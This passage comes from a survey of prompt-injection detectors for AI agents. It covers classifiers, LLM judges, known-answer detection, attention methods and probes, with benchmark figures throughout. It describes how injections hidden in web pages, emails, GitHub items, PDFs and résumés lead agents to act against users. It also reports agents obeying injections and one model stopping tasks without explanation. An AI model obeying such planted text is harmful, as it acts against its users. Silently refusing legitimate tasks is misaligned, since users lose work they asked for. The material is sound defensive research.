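Prompt Guard 2 also missed many passages that contained explicit instructions. It caught all of those from one attack, but only 13% of those in captions, fewer than 1% of those in pop-ups, and none of those in forum posts or emails. Its overall detection rate was 9.3%, with a false positive rate of 0.4%. A prompted GPT-4o had the highest overall detection rate, at 27.7%. The detectors with an adjustable threshold had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.61, so a different threshold would not have helped much. When Liu, Wang and colleagues rewrote the forum attacks to keep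 their aim but remove the explicit instructions, GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%.

The false-positive rates are per passage, and a web page usually has several passages. The five detectors together flagged 2.5% of harmless comments and bug reports. With an average of 6.7 such passages per page, about 15.5% of harmless pages would trigger an alarm if the errors were independent.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) points out that the benchmark has no pairs of pages that are identical except for the injection, so a detector could benefit from other differences between the attacked and harmless texts. Liu, Wang and colleagues checked one such difference by producing the harmless captions with the same software as the malicious ones, and the detectors still raised no false alarms on them. Differences of this kind would make detection easier, so they cannot explain the detectors' poor results.

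### Why rankings change from test to test

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) found that the best classifier depends on the test and on how many false alarms the operator can accept. They trained detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on three collections from other sources. The detectors included DeBERTa, a similar encoder called RoBERTa, and a simple model based only on which words and word pairs occur. Some versions added hand-written rules for features such as attempts to change the language model's role.

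The table compares the winners on two measures. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed attacks against false alarms at a single threshold. The last column gives the highest detection rate at 1% false positives.

| Test | Best macro-F1 | Best detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | DeBERTa, 0.75 | RoBERTa with rules, 46% |
| Injections and harmless prompts with suspicious words | Word-based model, 0.81 | DeBERTa, 35% |
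| A standard injection benchmark | Text-embedding model with rules, 0.73 | RoBERTa with rules, 12% |

LLM Guard, a ready-made product that uses ProtectAI's classifier, had the sharpest drop in detection between the two tests. It had the best detection rate on the standard benchmark at false positive rates of both 1% and 5%. On the second test, whose harmless prompts come from a collection called NotInject, it caught no attacks at 1% and only 0.3% of them at 5%.

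The order of the other detectors is less certain. The training set was small, and DeBERTa's detection rate of 35% varied by about 19 points depending on the training prompts. The first test also used harmful requests rather than injections. But Prompt Guard 2, a finished product with far more training data, is similarly uneven. Mozilla.ai's *Prompt Guard* reports that the product caught 97% of attacks in one dataset but had an F1 score of only 0.24 on another. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct.

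### What the passage leaves out

A classifier that sees only the passage has no information about what the user asked for, and better training doesn't change that. Suppose 100 invoices contain the same request for payment, and the user wanted the invoice paid in 70 cases but only summarised in the other 30. The classifier gives all 100 the same score, so it can either flag them all and raise 70 false alarms, or flag none and miss 30 injections.

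Developers have to choose between missing more attacks and raising more false alarms. Meta limited Prompt Guard 2 to explicit attempts to override instructions, which avoids many false alarms but leaves out politely worded injections. A detector can instead flag any instruction in the data. *PIShield* (2025), which describes a detector based on a model's internal features, acknowledges that this approach may cause false alarms when the data legitimately contain instructions.

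Giving the classifier the user's request would supply the missing information, but the classifier also has to use it. PromptShield receives the application's prompt together with the data, but many of its training attacks follow a few templates, so it may be able to recognise an attack by its template without comparing the injected task with the prompt. Fomin gave Prompt Guard 2 whole conversations, split into 512-token segments to fit its input limit. In a long conversation, the user's request and the injection can end up in different segments, and the classifier then scores each without the other.

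### Does wider training data help?

There is some evidence that more varied training examples would reduce these failures. When Jacob and colleagues increased PromptShield's training set from 1,000 to 20,000 items, the share of attacks it detected at a 1% false positive rate rose from 62.0% to 94.8%. Including chatbot conversations in the training data reduced the false positive rate on such conversations from 0.32% to 0.06% at the strictest threshold.

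Both gains had limits. At a 0.05% false positive rate, detection was 50.7% with 5,000 training items and 47.5% with 20,000, so the extra data did not help when false alarms had to be rare. At the same rate, adding the conversations lowered detection on application data from 70.9% to 53.7%.

Training on examples of one attack may also do little to help a classifier detect another. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on half of the malicious forum posts. It caught 90% of the other half and none of the passages from any other attack. That classifier learned from only 42 attacks, but Fomin found something similar with much more data. Accuracy on the indirect-injection datasets was 62.3% when they were left out of training one at a time and 61.6% when they were all left out at once, so the probe had evidently gained little from seeing other indirect injections. Fomin also tried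 seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on particular datasets, and the best improved accuracy by 0.7 points.

None of these experiments shows what would happen with hundreds of datasets instead of 18. For now, adding data from the application where the classifier will run seems most useful. Meta recommends this for Prompt Guard 2, and the drop in false alarms on Enron emails, from 17% to under 1%, suggests how large the benefit can be. An operator can usually collect harmless examples from ordinary traffic, but realistic attacks on a new application are harder to obtain. The classifier may also still miss kinds of attack the operator did not think to include.

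## Can a language model spot an injection by reading it?

A large language model can compare a passage with the user's request, unlike a classifier that receives only the passage. It also needs no labelled examples, because a developer can describe in plain English what to look for. Researchers have used language models as detectors in three ways: asking a second model whether a passage contains an injection, testing whether the passage takes control of a model set up for this test, and relying on the agent doing the user's task to detect and report the injection.

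### Asking a second model

In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) placed a second model between an agent and its tool outputs. This model checks each output for an injection and copies out any injected text it finds. Models often get spaces or punctuation slightly wrong when they copy, so ordinary code looks for the same words in the same order and deletes the matching passage. The agent then continues with the remaining text. In the newsletter example, the user would still get a summary of all five emails.

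The test used AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as the agent and four standard attack styles. The table's attack success rate counts an attacker's goal as reached if any of the four styles worked.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 84.3% | 11.2% | 6.8% | 51% |
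| GPT-4o as judge | 99.8% | 0.07% | 0.5% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 99.9% | 0.56% | 0% | 72% |
| o4-mini as judge | 99.5% | 0.34% | 0.1% | 76% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 78.0% | 28.4% | 18.9% | 30% |

If 1% of a million tool outputs were attacks, the GPT-4o judge would catch about 9,980 of the 10,000 attacks and raise about 690 false alarms. None of the trained classifiers in the previous section performed nearly as well.

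GPT-3.5, the oldest model, was very sensitive to the wording of the judge's prompt. It could not explain what a prompt injection was, and it missed 60% of attacks when its prompt didn't include a definition. With a definition, it missed 16%, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.06% to 11.2%. Shi and colleagues report that newer models did equally well with different prompts. Accuracy also depended on model size. The smallest model in the open Qwen3 family, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 63% of clean outputs when it answered directly and missed 76% of attacks when it reasoned first. The 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors either way.

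AgentDojo had been public for a year by then, so its attacks might have been in the judges' training data. Shi and colleagues checked by giving GPT-4.1 the beginnings of the benchmark's texts and comparing its continuations with the originals. Only 3.5% of the continuations were similar enough to suggest memorisation.

A more likely reason for the high scores is that these attacks are easy to recognise. They introduce the injected task with well-known phrases, and the task usually has nothing to do with the user's request. GPT-4o, with a different prompt, did much worse on the web attacks in WAInjectBench, many of which contain no instruction.

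### Prosecutor, defender and judge

If a model starts its answer by calling a text suspicious, it may go on to justify that claim and raise a false alarm. *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) tries to prevent this by splitting the work among three copies of a model. One writes an argument that the text is an injection, another writes an argument that it is harmless, and a third reads both and classifies the text.

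They compared this arrangement with a single judge, using three models small enough to run on a local computer. The attacks were 5,000 emails from LLMail-Inject, a public contest to attack an email assistant. The harmless texts were 330 prompts from NotInject, which contain words typical of attacks.

| Model | Attacks caught, single judge | Attacks caught, CourtGuard | Harmless prompts flagged, single judge | Harmless prompts flagged, CourtGuard |
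|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.7% | 73.8% | 41.5% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 59.8% | 14.9% | 9.4% | 5.5% |
| Phi-4 mini | 17.4% | 25.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

CourtGuard raised fewer false alarms than the single judge with two of the models, but it missed many more attacks. On a third dataset, from the company Qualifire, it flagged fewer harmless prompts and caught fewer attacks with all three models, though the paper's tables are inconsistent about how many fewer. Wu and Maslowski conclude that the single judge is the better detector overall. They adjusted the prompts on Gemma using 19 examples and reused them for the other two models, which may explain some of the weak results. Even so, none of the results in the table combines a high detection rate with few false alarms, as GPT-4o's did on AgentDojo.

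### Judges on real text

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, used language models as judges on ordinary traffic, where attacks are rare. They searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that the site does not display but an agent would receive. Software found such text in 4.9 million items. A fast model, told to flag anything doubtful, picked out 34,448 of these, and a stronger model re-examined and categorized each one.

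Nakibly and Babo removed text that came from the projects' own templates, then checked the remaining 5,251 items by hand. The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of them as attacks, but only 32 were. The 987 wrong labels were only 0.02% of the items with hidden text, but they made up 97% of the attack labels because real attacks were so rare, at one in 3.3 million items. Nakibly and Babo found another 11 attacks among items that the model had put in a milder category. Their count leaves out any attacks that the models discarded earlier.

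The judges saw an item's title and hidden text, but they also needed some information they didn't have, such as its visible body and the project's code. In 101 cases, the supposed attack was a project's instruction to its own agents. Such an instruction can have the same wording as an outsider's command, so telling them apart requires knowing who wrote the text and whose agent it addresses.

Knowing the user's request helps a judge recognise an instruction that conflicts with it, but helps less with a false statement about the task. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built 90 test cases around such statements. In one, an agent must settle a refund, and the user has told it to rely on the shop's order record, which authorises $899.99. In the evidence, the buyer may ask outright for $1,074.99 or state as fact that this is the authorised total. Zhang and colleagues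 count both as injections because the buyer has no authority to set the amount. Under Kale and Vishwanath's definition, only the outright request clearly qualifies.

DRIFT, one of the defences in the test, has a language model remove instructions in tool outputs that conflict with the user's request. With GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it completely removed 78% to 85% of the planted texts that pushed the attacker's goal directly, but only 26% to 34% of those that misstated the facts or the meaning of a figure. This weakness may become more important because, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering (manipulating people through plausible stories) rather than simple commands to override earlier instructions.

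### Why a judge can be injected

A prompted judge, like the agent, receives its instructions and the suspicious passage as one sequence of tokens. It therefore has the same weakness, and an attacker can try to influence its verdict through the passage. Sublime Security gives examples of such attacks, in which text is meant to make a security scanner pass a malicious message. A small encoder classifier can also make mistakes, but it only produces a score and has no instructions to override.

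A model that often obeys injections can still be good at recognising them. In the PromptArmor test, GPT-4.1 carried out 55% of the attackers' goals when it worked as an agent without a defence, but missed only 0.13% of the contaminated outputs when it worked as a judge, checking them for injections. The agent reads an injection while deciding what to do next, whereas the judge answers a question about the text. The attacks were also addressed to the agent, not the judge.

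Developers can make the judge harder to influence. Nakibly and Babo enclosed the hidden text in markers, deleted any imitation markers from inside it, and told the judges never to follow instructions between the markers. These precautions reduce the risk, but they still depend on the model respecting the markers. Developers can also limit the damage by giving the judge no tools, so that an injected judge can at worst return a wrong answer. In PromptArmor, a wrong answer could still let the injection reach the agent or cause the software to delete the wrong words.

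### Known-answer detection

Known-answer detection uses this weakness. The developer gives the model a trivial task and checks whether a passage disrupts it, rather than asking the model to judge the passage.

Before the agent reads the newsletter, the detector generates a random key, say TQXWMRB. It then prompts a separate model to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows, which is the newsletter. If the newsletter is clean, the model should reply "TQXWMRB". If the model instead starts to reply about forwarding ten messages, the key is missing and the detector flags the newsletter. The separate model has no mailbox, so it can't forward any messages.

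The rule needs no threshold. A passage counts as clean if the key appears anywhere in the reply and as contaminated if it does not. The rule wrongly flags a harmless passage if the passage distracts the model from repeating the key. It also misses an injection that fails to take control, because the model still repeats the key. Making a model more resistant to injections would therefore make it a worse detector.

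Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) drew the opposite conclusion in *DataSentinel* and trained the detector model to be easier to hijack. Their training is a game between a simulated attacker and the defender, and it depends on how likely the model is to produce the key. Let L be the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the key after reading a text, so a small L means the key is likely.

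Each round has two steps. In the attacker's step, the detector stays fixed while an automated search adjusts the contaminated texts. The search tries to make L small, so that the key still appears, while also making the application's own model carry out the injected task. In the defender's step, the texts stay fixed and training changes the detector's weights to minimise

average L on clean texts − average L on contaminated texts

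This makes the key more likely after a clean text and less likely after a contaminated one. The next round starts with the new detector, so the attacker has to search again. The error rates settled near zero within three rounds. The training used 500 summarisation examples and took about three hours on one graphics chip.

The evaluation combined seven language tasks, such as spotting spam and correcting grammar, with seven injected tasks. The table compares three ways of using the same model, Mistral 7B. The detection rates are for an attack optimised by an automated method, and all figures are averages over the tasks.

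| Method | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 74% | 95% |
| Known-answer detection, untrained model | 91% | 7% |
| DataSentinel | 99.9% | 0.1% |

When asked directly, this small model classified nearly every text as an injection. It was a fairly good detector when it only had to repeat a key, and training removed most of the remaining errors. But the test included only 700 clean texts, so the true false-positive rate could be several times higher than the measured 0.1%.

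The results did not carry over to agents. When Shi and colleagues ran DataSentinel on AgentDojo, its false-positive rate was again 0.1%, but it missed 49% of contaminated tool outputs, and attackers still achieved 39% of their goals. Their paper shares three authors with the DataSentinel paper, so bias against DataSentinel is unlikely to explain the result. AgentDojo's tool outputs are quite different from the short texts DataSentinel was trained on, which may partly explain the gap.

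DataSentinel also had trouble when the attacker's task was the same kind as the application's. In one test, where both tasks were to rate the sentiment of a text, it missed 87% of attacks designed for this detector. For the other six applications, it missed at most 6%. Liu and colleagues explain that an attacker who only wants a wrong rating doesn't need to introduce a new instruction. Zhang and colleagues' false refund amounts don't need one either.

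Like a classifier that sees only the passage, the detector does not see the user's request. *Hybrid Real-time Framework for Detecting Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks* (Prakash, Lind and De La Cruz, 2026) reports that later research found a more fundamental problem, a structural weakness in known-answer detection that training the detector does not remove.

### Time and cost

After reading a passage, a language model has to write an answer token by token, whereas a classifier produces one number. DataSentinel took about 1.6 seconds per text on an older workstation chip, which added only about 10% to the 15.3 seconds the application's own model took per task. A version with one billion parameters took 0.7 seconds and was nearly as accurate. Wu and Maslowski say a judge on a local computer may take several seconds, compared with about 0.02 seconds for Sentinel, a classifier from Qualifire.

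Checking a million tool outputs on one chip would take about 444 hours at 1.6 seconds each, and less than six hours at 0.02 seconds each. Slower methods are not always more accurate. Sentinel classified 97.6% of Qualifire's test set correctly, while neither the single judge nor CourtGuard exceeded 76% with any of the three models. But Qualifire made both Sentinel and the test set, so the test may have favoured Sentinel.

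An operator can avoid most of the computation by running a slow, strong model only on suspicious items. Nakibly and Babo first searched for hidden text, processing about 4,300 items a second on a laptop-class machine and passing only 3.4% of them to a fast model. Fewer than one item in 4,000 reached the stronger model. The saving depends on that first search, however, which did not check visible text for injections.

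### Does the agent report what it notices?

Using the agent itself as the detector would require the least extra computation, since it already reads every tool output. To be useful in that role, it has to report the injection as well as resist it.

In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) asked two assistants, Claude and Codex, to write answer sheets for an algebra quiz. The printed page had five problems and an optional challenge. One version of the PDF also contained hidden text that software could extract, including a sixth problem and several requests addressed to AI systems. Both assistants mentioned the hidden text and ignored the requests about their identity and a digital signature, but solved the sixth problem correctly. Neither included a sixth problem in its answers for the version without hidden text.

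The extra equation did no harm, and the user could tell from the answer sheets that something was odd. But noticing the hidden text did not stop an assistant from treating it as part of the task. Similarly, a model may recognise an injection in its reasoning and still obey it. Howard ran each assistant only once per version, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

Nakibly and Babo gave five current models simulated tools and tested them on the 43 attacks they had found on GitHub. They did not ask the models to look for injections.

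| Model | Pointed out the injection | Returned no answer | Carried out at least part of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12 of 43 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 | 0 | 8 |

Only eight of the 215 responses carried out any part of the injection, but only 42 pointed it out. Opus and Terra were equally safe by the usual measure, though Terra usually gave no sign of an attack. Opus often stopped without an explanation, which also blocked the user's task. It returned no answer in six cases even after the hidden text had been removed, so an empty reply doesn't reliably indicate an injection. Each model had one attempt per attack. A language model counted the warnings, and people checked the cases of compliance.

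The agents in Zhang and colleagues' refund disputes and similar tasks called out planted text even less often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly resisted the text in 44% of runs and GLM-5 in 25%. Sonnet identified it as manipulation in 43% of the runs where it resisted and GLM-5 in 18%, or about 19% and 5% of all runs. More often, the agents just cited the record that the user had told them to trust. Both models were most likely to call out text that pushed a new goal and least likely to call out false factual claims.

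A defence can make an agent safer but less likely to report an attack. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the user's request after every tool output, Sonnet followed the planted text in 5% of runs instead of 12%. But it also flagged manipulation less often, and the share of runs in which it showed no reaction to the text rose from 43% to 71%.

Consumer products seem to behave similarly. In *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*, a small test by the marketing site Search Engine World, one assistant obeyed a hidden injection and three warned the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a much larger public competition, in which an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no clue. Participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from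 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every model failed at least once.

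## How often are harmless instructions flagged by mistake?

Recipes, manuals, meeting notes and code comments are full of instructions. Most are meant for human readers, but some are part of the user's task, such as the steps in a program's manual when the user wants that program installed. A detector that flags either kind can stop legitimate work.

Published false-positive rates range from zero to over 90%, depending on the detector and the harmless text. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a combined defence wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved documents. Most of these false alarms came from text that resembled instructions, such as technical documentation describing system commands.

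### Suspicious words in harmless sentences

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, tested whether single words can set off a detector. They looked for words, such as "ignore", that rank much higher by frequency in attacks than in ordinary prompts. A language model and three people with security expertise narrowed down the list. GPT-4o-mini then used the remaining words to write the NotInject dataset, which has 339 harmless texts, split equally between those with one, two and three of the words.

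The table compares false positives on NotInject with false positives on ordinary harmless text, and adds the share of attacks each detector caught.

| Detector | NotInject texts flagged | Ordinary texts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
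| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

The first three detectors also flagged most of the ordinary texts, so trigger words explain only part of their errors. The effect of trigger words is clearer in ProtectAI's classifier, which had a false-positive rate three times as high on NotInject as on the ordinary texts. For example, it flagged a question about whether to ignore a warning in some code. Llama Guard 3 raised almost no false alarms on NotInject, but it missed 72% of attacks.

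InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own classifier. After a first round of training, they gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing the flagged tokens, and retrained the classifier from scratch with these texts included. The false-positive rate on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and the detection rate rose slightly. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote the NotInject texts, and both sets used one, two or three chosen words per text, so the result may overstate the benefit for other kinds of text.

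In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) added harmless but suspicious-looking examples to the training data of two classifiers. This nearly eliminated false alarms on test prompts curated in a similar style, but many remained on real security-related prompts from public collections. One detector had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data and still flagged about a third of these real prompts. No threshold kept the F1 score at 0.95 or higher while limiting false alarms to 10% of the real prompts. Shire and Kim chose the prompts to provoke false alarms, so the rate in everyday use should be lower.

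Some newer safety filters make far fewer mistakes on NotInject. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the filter Granite flagged 1.8% of the texts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rates were 0% and 3.5%, and two other filters flagged nothing. But these filters screen for unsafe content in general, and such a filter can have few false positives and still miss most injections, as Llama Guard 3 does.

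### False alarms on ordinary tool outputs

Agents also read many records, lists and confirmation messages, which look quite different from the prompts in most tests. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) collected harmless examples by replaying the tool calls that solve each AgentDojo task, with no attacker and no language model. Liu did the same with τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The table shows five of the study's fifteen detectors. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's tool outputs.

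| Detector | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench outputs flagged | AgentDojo attacks caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger model) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% |

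PIGuard gave the same scores as InjecGuard on every input, so Liu reports them as one detector. The retraining against trigger words evidently did not prevent false alarms here. PIGuard gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to a message saying only that a password had been updated.

The false alarms more likely came from the outputs' unfamiliar format than from confusion between helpful and malicious commands, because the flagged outputs contained no instructions. ProtectAI's classifier flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails, and Horizon-Labs, which had the best results, was trained on agent-style inputs. Testing on ordinary prose would not have shown an operator ProtectAI's problem, but testing on another agent benchmark might have, because detectors with many false alarms on AgentDojo tended to have many on τ-bench too.

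A threshold chosen on one kind of text may not work on another. In a one-person project, *Prompt-Injection Classification*, Behring (2026) set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate. On unfamiliar datasets, the rate was 6.7% for a word-based classifier and 11.5% for a fine-tuned encoder. This was a hard test because about half the harmless texts came from NotInject. A third classifier's rate stayed at 1%, but it caught only 6.3% of attacks.

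### Does an instruction serve the user's task?

Giving a detector the user's request can raise its false-positive rate. Sheltron, a detector in Liu's study, accepts the request as an extra input, although its documentation does not describe this use. With the request included, its false-positive rate rose from 10.6% to 26.0% on AgentDojo and from 4.4% to 69.7% on τ-bench.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AlignSentinel*, trained a detector to compare the instructions in a text with the user's request. It sorts tool outputs into those whose instructions conflict with the user's task, those whose instructions support it, and those without instructions. For example, when a user asks a writing assistant to improve a text, the assistant may call a grammar tool, which may recommend simplifying complex sentences. Following that instruction is part of the user's task.

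AlignSentinel uses attention scores, which measure how much a language model draws on one token when processing another. Each layer of the model has many attention heads, and each head computes its own scores. AlignSentinel pairs every token in the tool output with every token in the user's request, and lists each pair's scores from all heads and layers. In the more accurate of its two versions, a small neural network processes each list separately, averages the results and chooses one of the three classes. Jia and colleagues found that attention to the user's request was weaker when the tool output contained conflicting instructions.

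GPT-4o generated the evaluation examples for 80 agents in eight domains, such as coding, shopping and teaching. In the indirect-injection part, half the tool outputs contain conflicting instructions, a quarter contain helpful ones and a quarter contain none. The other detectors compared include a text classifier by Chen and colleagues and two methods that use a model's internal signals, Attention Tracker and a detector by Abdelnabi and colleagues. The table gives averages over the eight domains.

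| Detector | Indirect: false positives | Indirect: attacks missed | Direct: false positives | Direct: attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelnabi and colleagues | 20% | 24% | 18% | 27% |
| DataSentinel | 14% | 16% | 49% | 49% |
| Attention Tracker | 9% | 15% | 1% | 80% |
| Chen and colleagues | 1% | 5% | 13% | 17% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0% | 89% | 0% | 98% |
| AlignSentinel | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

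The averages combine domains with very different false-positive rates. DataSentinel flagged 48% of harmless tool outputs in entertainment and 46% in language tasks, but no more than 6% in any other domain. Half of the harmless outputs contain helpful instructions, so a detector that flagged every instruction and nothing else would have a false-positive rate of 50%. DataSentinel may have been doing something close to this in those two domains, but the published rates do not separate harmless outputs that contain instructions from those that don't.

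AlignSentinel's figures round to zero, though another table in the same paper gives slightly higher averages, and there this version misses up to 3% of attacks. AlignSentinel also did well when Jia and colleagues trained it on four domains and tested it on the other four. On a benchmark from other researchers, it made almost no errors on tool outputs but missed 4% to 10% of direct attacks, depending on the language model.

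The attention scores may not be the main reason for its success against indirect injections, since Chen and colleagues' classifier was trained on the same data and did almost as well. The training and test examples also came from the same generator, and real helpful instructions are probably more varied.

### When the agent needs the instruction

In AgentDojo, an agent can usually ignore every instruction it finds in a tool output and still finish its task. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks in which ignoring every instruction does not work. Each task includes at least one helpful instruction that the agent has to read, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. Combining them with attacker tasks gives 560 attack cases.

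The table shows how three classifiers affected an agent running on GPT-4o.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |

With ProtectAI or PIGuard, almost no attacks succeeded, but the agent could complete hardly any of its legitimate tasks. Li and colleagues attribute these failures to the classifiers being unable to tell helpful instructions from injections. That is probably only part of the explanation, because in Liu's study both classifiers flagged about 30% of AgentDojo outputs that contained no instructions. If they flagged outputs at the same rate here and the errors were independent, about 92% of seven-step tasks would lose at least one output.

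Prompt Guard 2 did not reduce the number of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, so it evidently let the helpful instructions through. Under attack, the agent completed far fewer tasks because the software discarded the whole tool output whenever the classifier found an injection, and that output often contained information the agent needed. So even a correct flag can stop the agent from completing the user's task, unless the software removes only the injected words, as PromptArmor tries to do.

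Some defences without a detector had similar problems. CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside data, had an attack success rate of zero but completed none of the tasks.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an agent reads a million tool outputs and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, contain an injection. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate raises 950 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. Only about 9% of its flags are correct. This share is called precision. If π is the share of outputs with an injection, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, then

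precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Even if the detector in this example caught every injection, only about 9% of its flags would be correct. If it caught 95% of injections, its false-positive rate would have to be about one in 1,050 for half its flags to be correct, and about one in 9,500 for 90% of them to be correct. At its strictest setting, PromptShield's largest model would be correct in about half its flags, but it would miss more than half of the injections.

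Combining several detectors can increase false positives. Liu and colleagues' WAInjectBench study found that different detectors tend to flag different harmless texts. When a text was flagged if any detector flagged it, the false-positive rate was almost the sum of the individual rates.

Precision also depends on which harmless items the detector checks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured this for detectors that examine an agent's whole run. One detector, with an AUROC of 0.879, raised about 12 false alerts for every correct one (7.6% precision) when 2% of runs contained attacks and the threshold was meant to catch 80% of those attacks. Its precision was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when all were difficult cases.

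Low precision matters less in the activation-based first filters that Kale and Vishwanath propose, where a false alarm costs only a second check.

### How common are injections?

Two large studies found that injections are rare in practice. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million addresses. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ and found hidden text meant to influence the screening in 2,030 of them, about 1%.

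More than 90% of these 2,030 résumés contained no hidden instruction. The applicants had usually hidden lists of skills or made-up experience, which may raise a résumé's score without telling the model to do anything. Applicants were already doing this in 2019, before language models were commonly used for screening. Zhang and colleagues count such text as prompt injection, but it would not qualify under a definition that requires a request to the agent. The published shares suggest that only about 140 résumés, or 0.07%, contained hidden instructions.

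The table applies the same hypothetical detector, with 95% detection and 1% false positives, to a million items of each kind.

| Items | Share with an injection | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés, any hidden manipulation | 1.0% | 9,800 | 9,900 | 50% |
| Résumés, hidden instructions only | 0.07% | 670 | 9,990 | 6% |
| Web pages | 0.0008% | 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% |

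The web figure is probably too low, because Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 known phrases and would have missed injections worded differently. An average over the web is also a poor guide to how often a particular agent will encounter injections, since attackers can choose which inboxes and sites to target.

When attacks are this rare, even a filter that seldom makes mistakes can flag more harmless pages than real attacks. Their search wrongly flagged only about one page in 110,000, yet fewer than half of the 20,350 pages it matched contained a real injection. Many of the others were tutorials, documentation and news articles that quoted or discussed injections.

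Zhang and colleagues also tested general detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden manipulation. PromptArmor caught seven of the 100 and raised five false alarms, while Prompt Guard caught five and raised six. Both look for explicit instructions, so they were unlikely to find a hidden list of skills. DataSentinel caught 87 but also flagged more than 9,000 of the 9,900 harmless résumés, although its false-positive rate on AgentDojo had been 0.1%.

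Zhang and colleagues built two detectors for résumé text that is hidden from human readers. One uses simple rules to find tiny or background-coloured text, then uses a language model to judge whether it is an attempt at manipulation. They estimate that 86% of its flags were correct. Most false alarms came from design elements and template leftovers. The other uses a model to compare the extracted text with images of the pages and identify what is missing from the images. About 93% of its flags were correct, but it cost 134 times as much per résumé.

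Résumés that both detectors flagged were much more likely to contain hidden manipulation than those that only one flagged. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of the 517 résumés that both had flagged, and all 100 contained hidden manipulation. Among the checked résumés that only one detector had flagged, the rule-based method was right 60% of the time and the image-based method 48%.

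## Can an injection be read from the model's internal activations?

Some detectors work from a model's activations instead of the text. The model has to compute these activations anyway, so an operator who runs it can get them with little extra computation. The first published results for such detectors were very good, often with an AUROC above 0.97. Results on agents have varied much more. One well-known method does little better than guessing, while linear probes trained on agents' own conversations reach an AUROC of about 0.93 to 0.98.

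### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is the simplest detector of this kind. To build one, a developer runs the model over a prompt, such as the conversation with the five emails, and stops before the model writes a reply. The developer then picks one layer and one token and records the activation there, which in Llama 3.1 8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. Developers usually pick the last token because a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last one can reflect the entire prompt.

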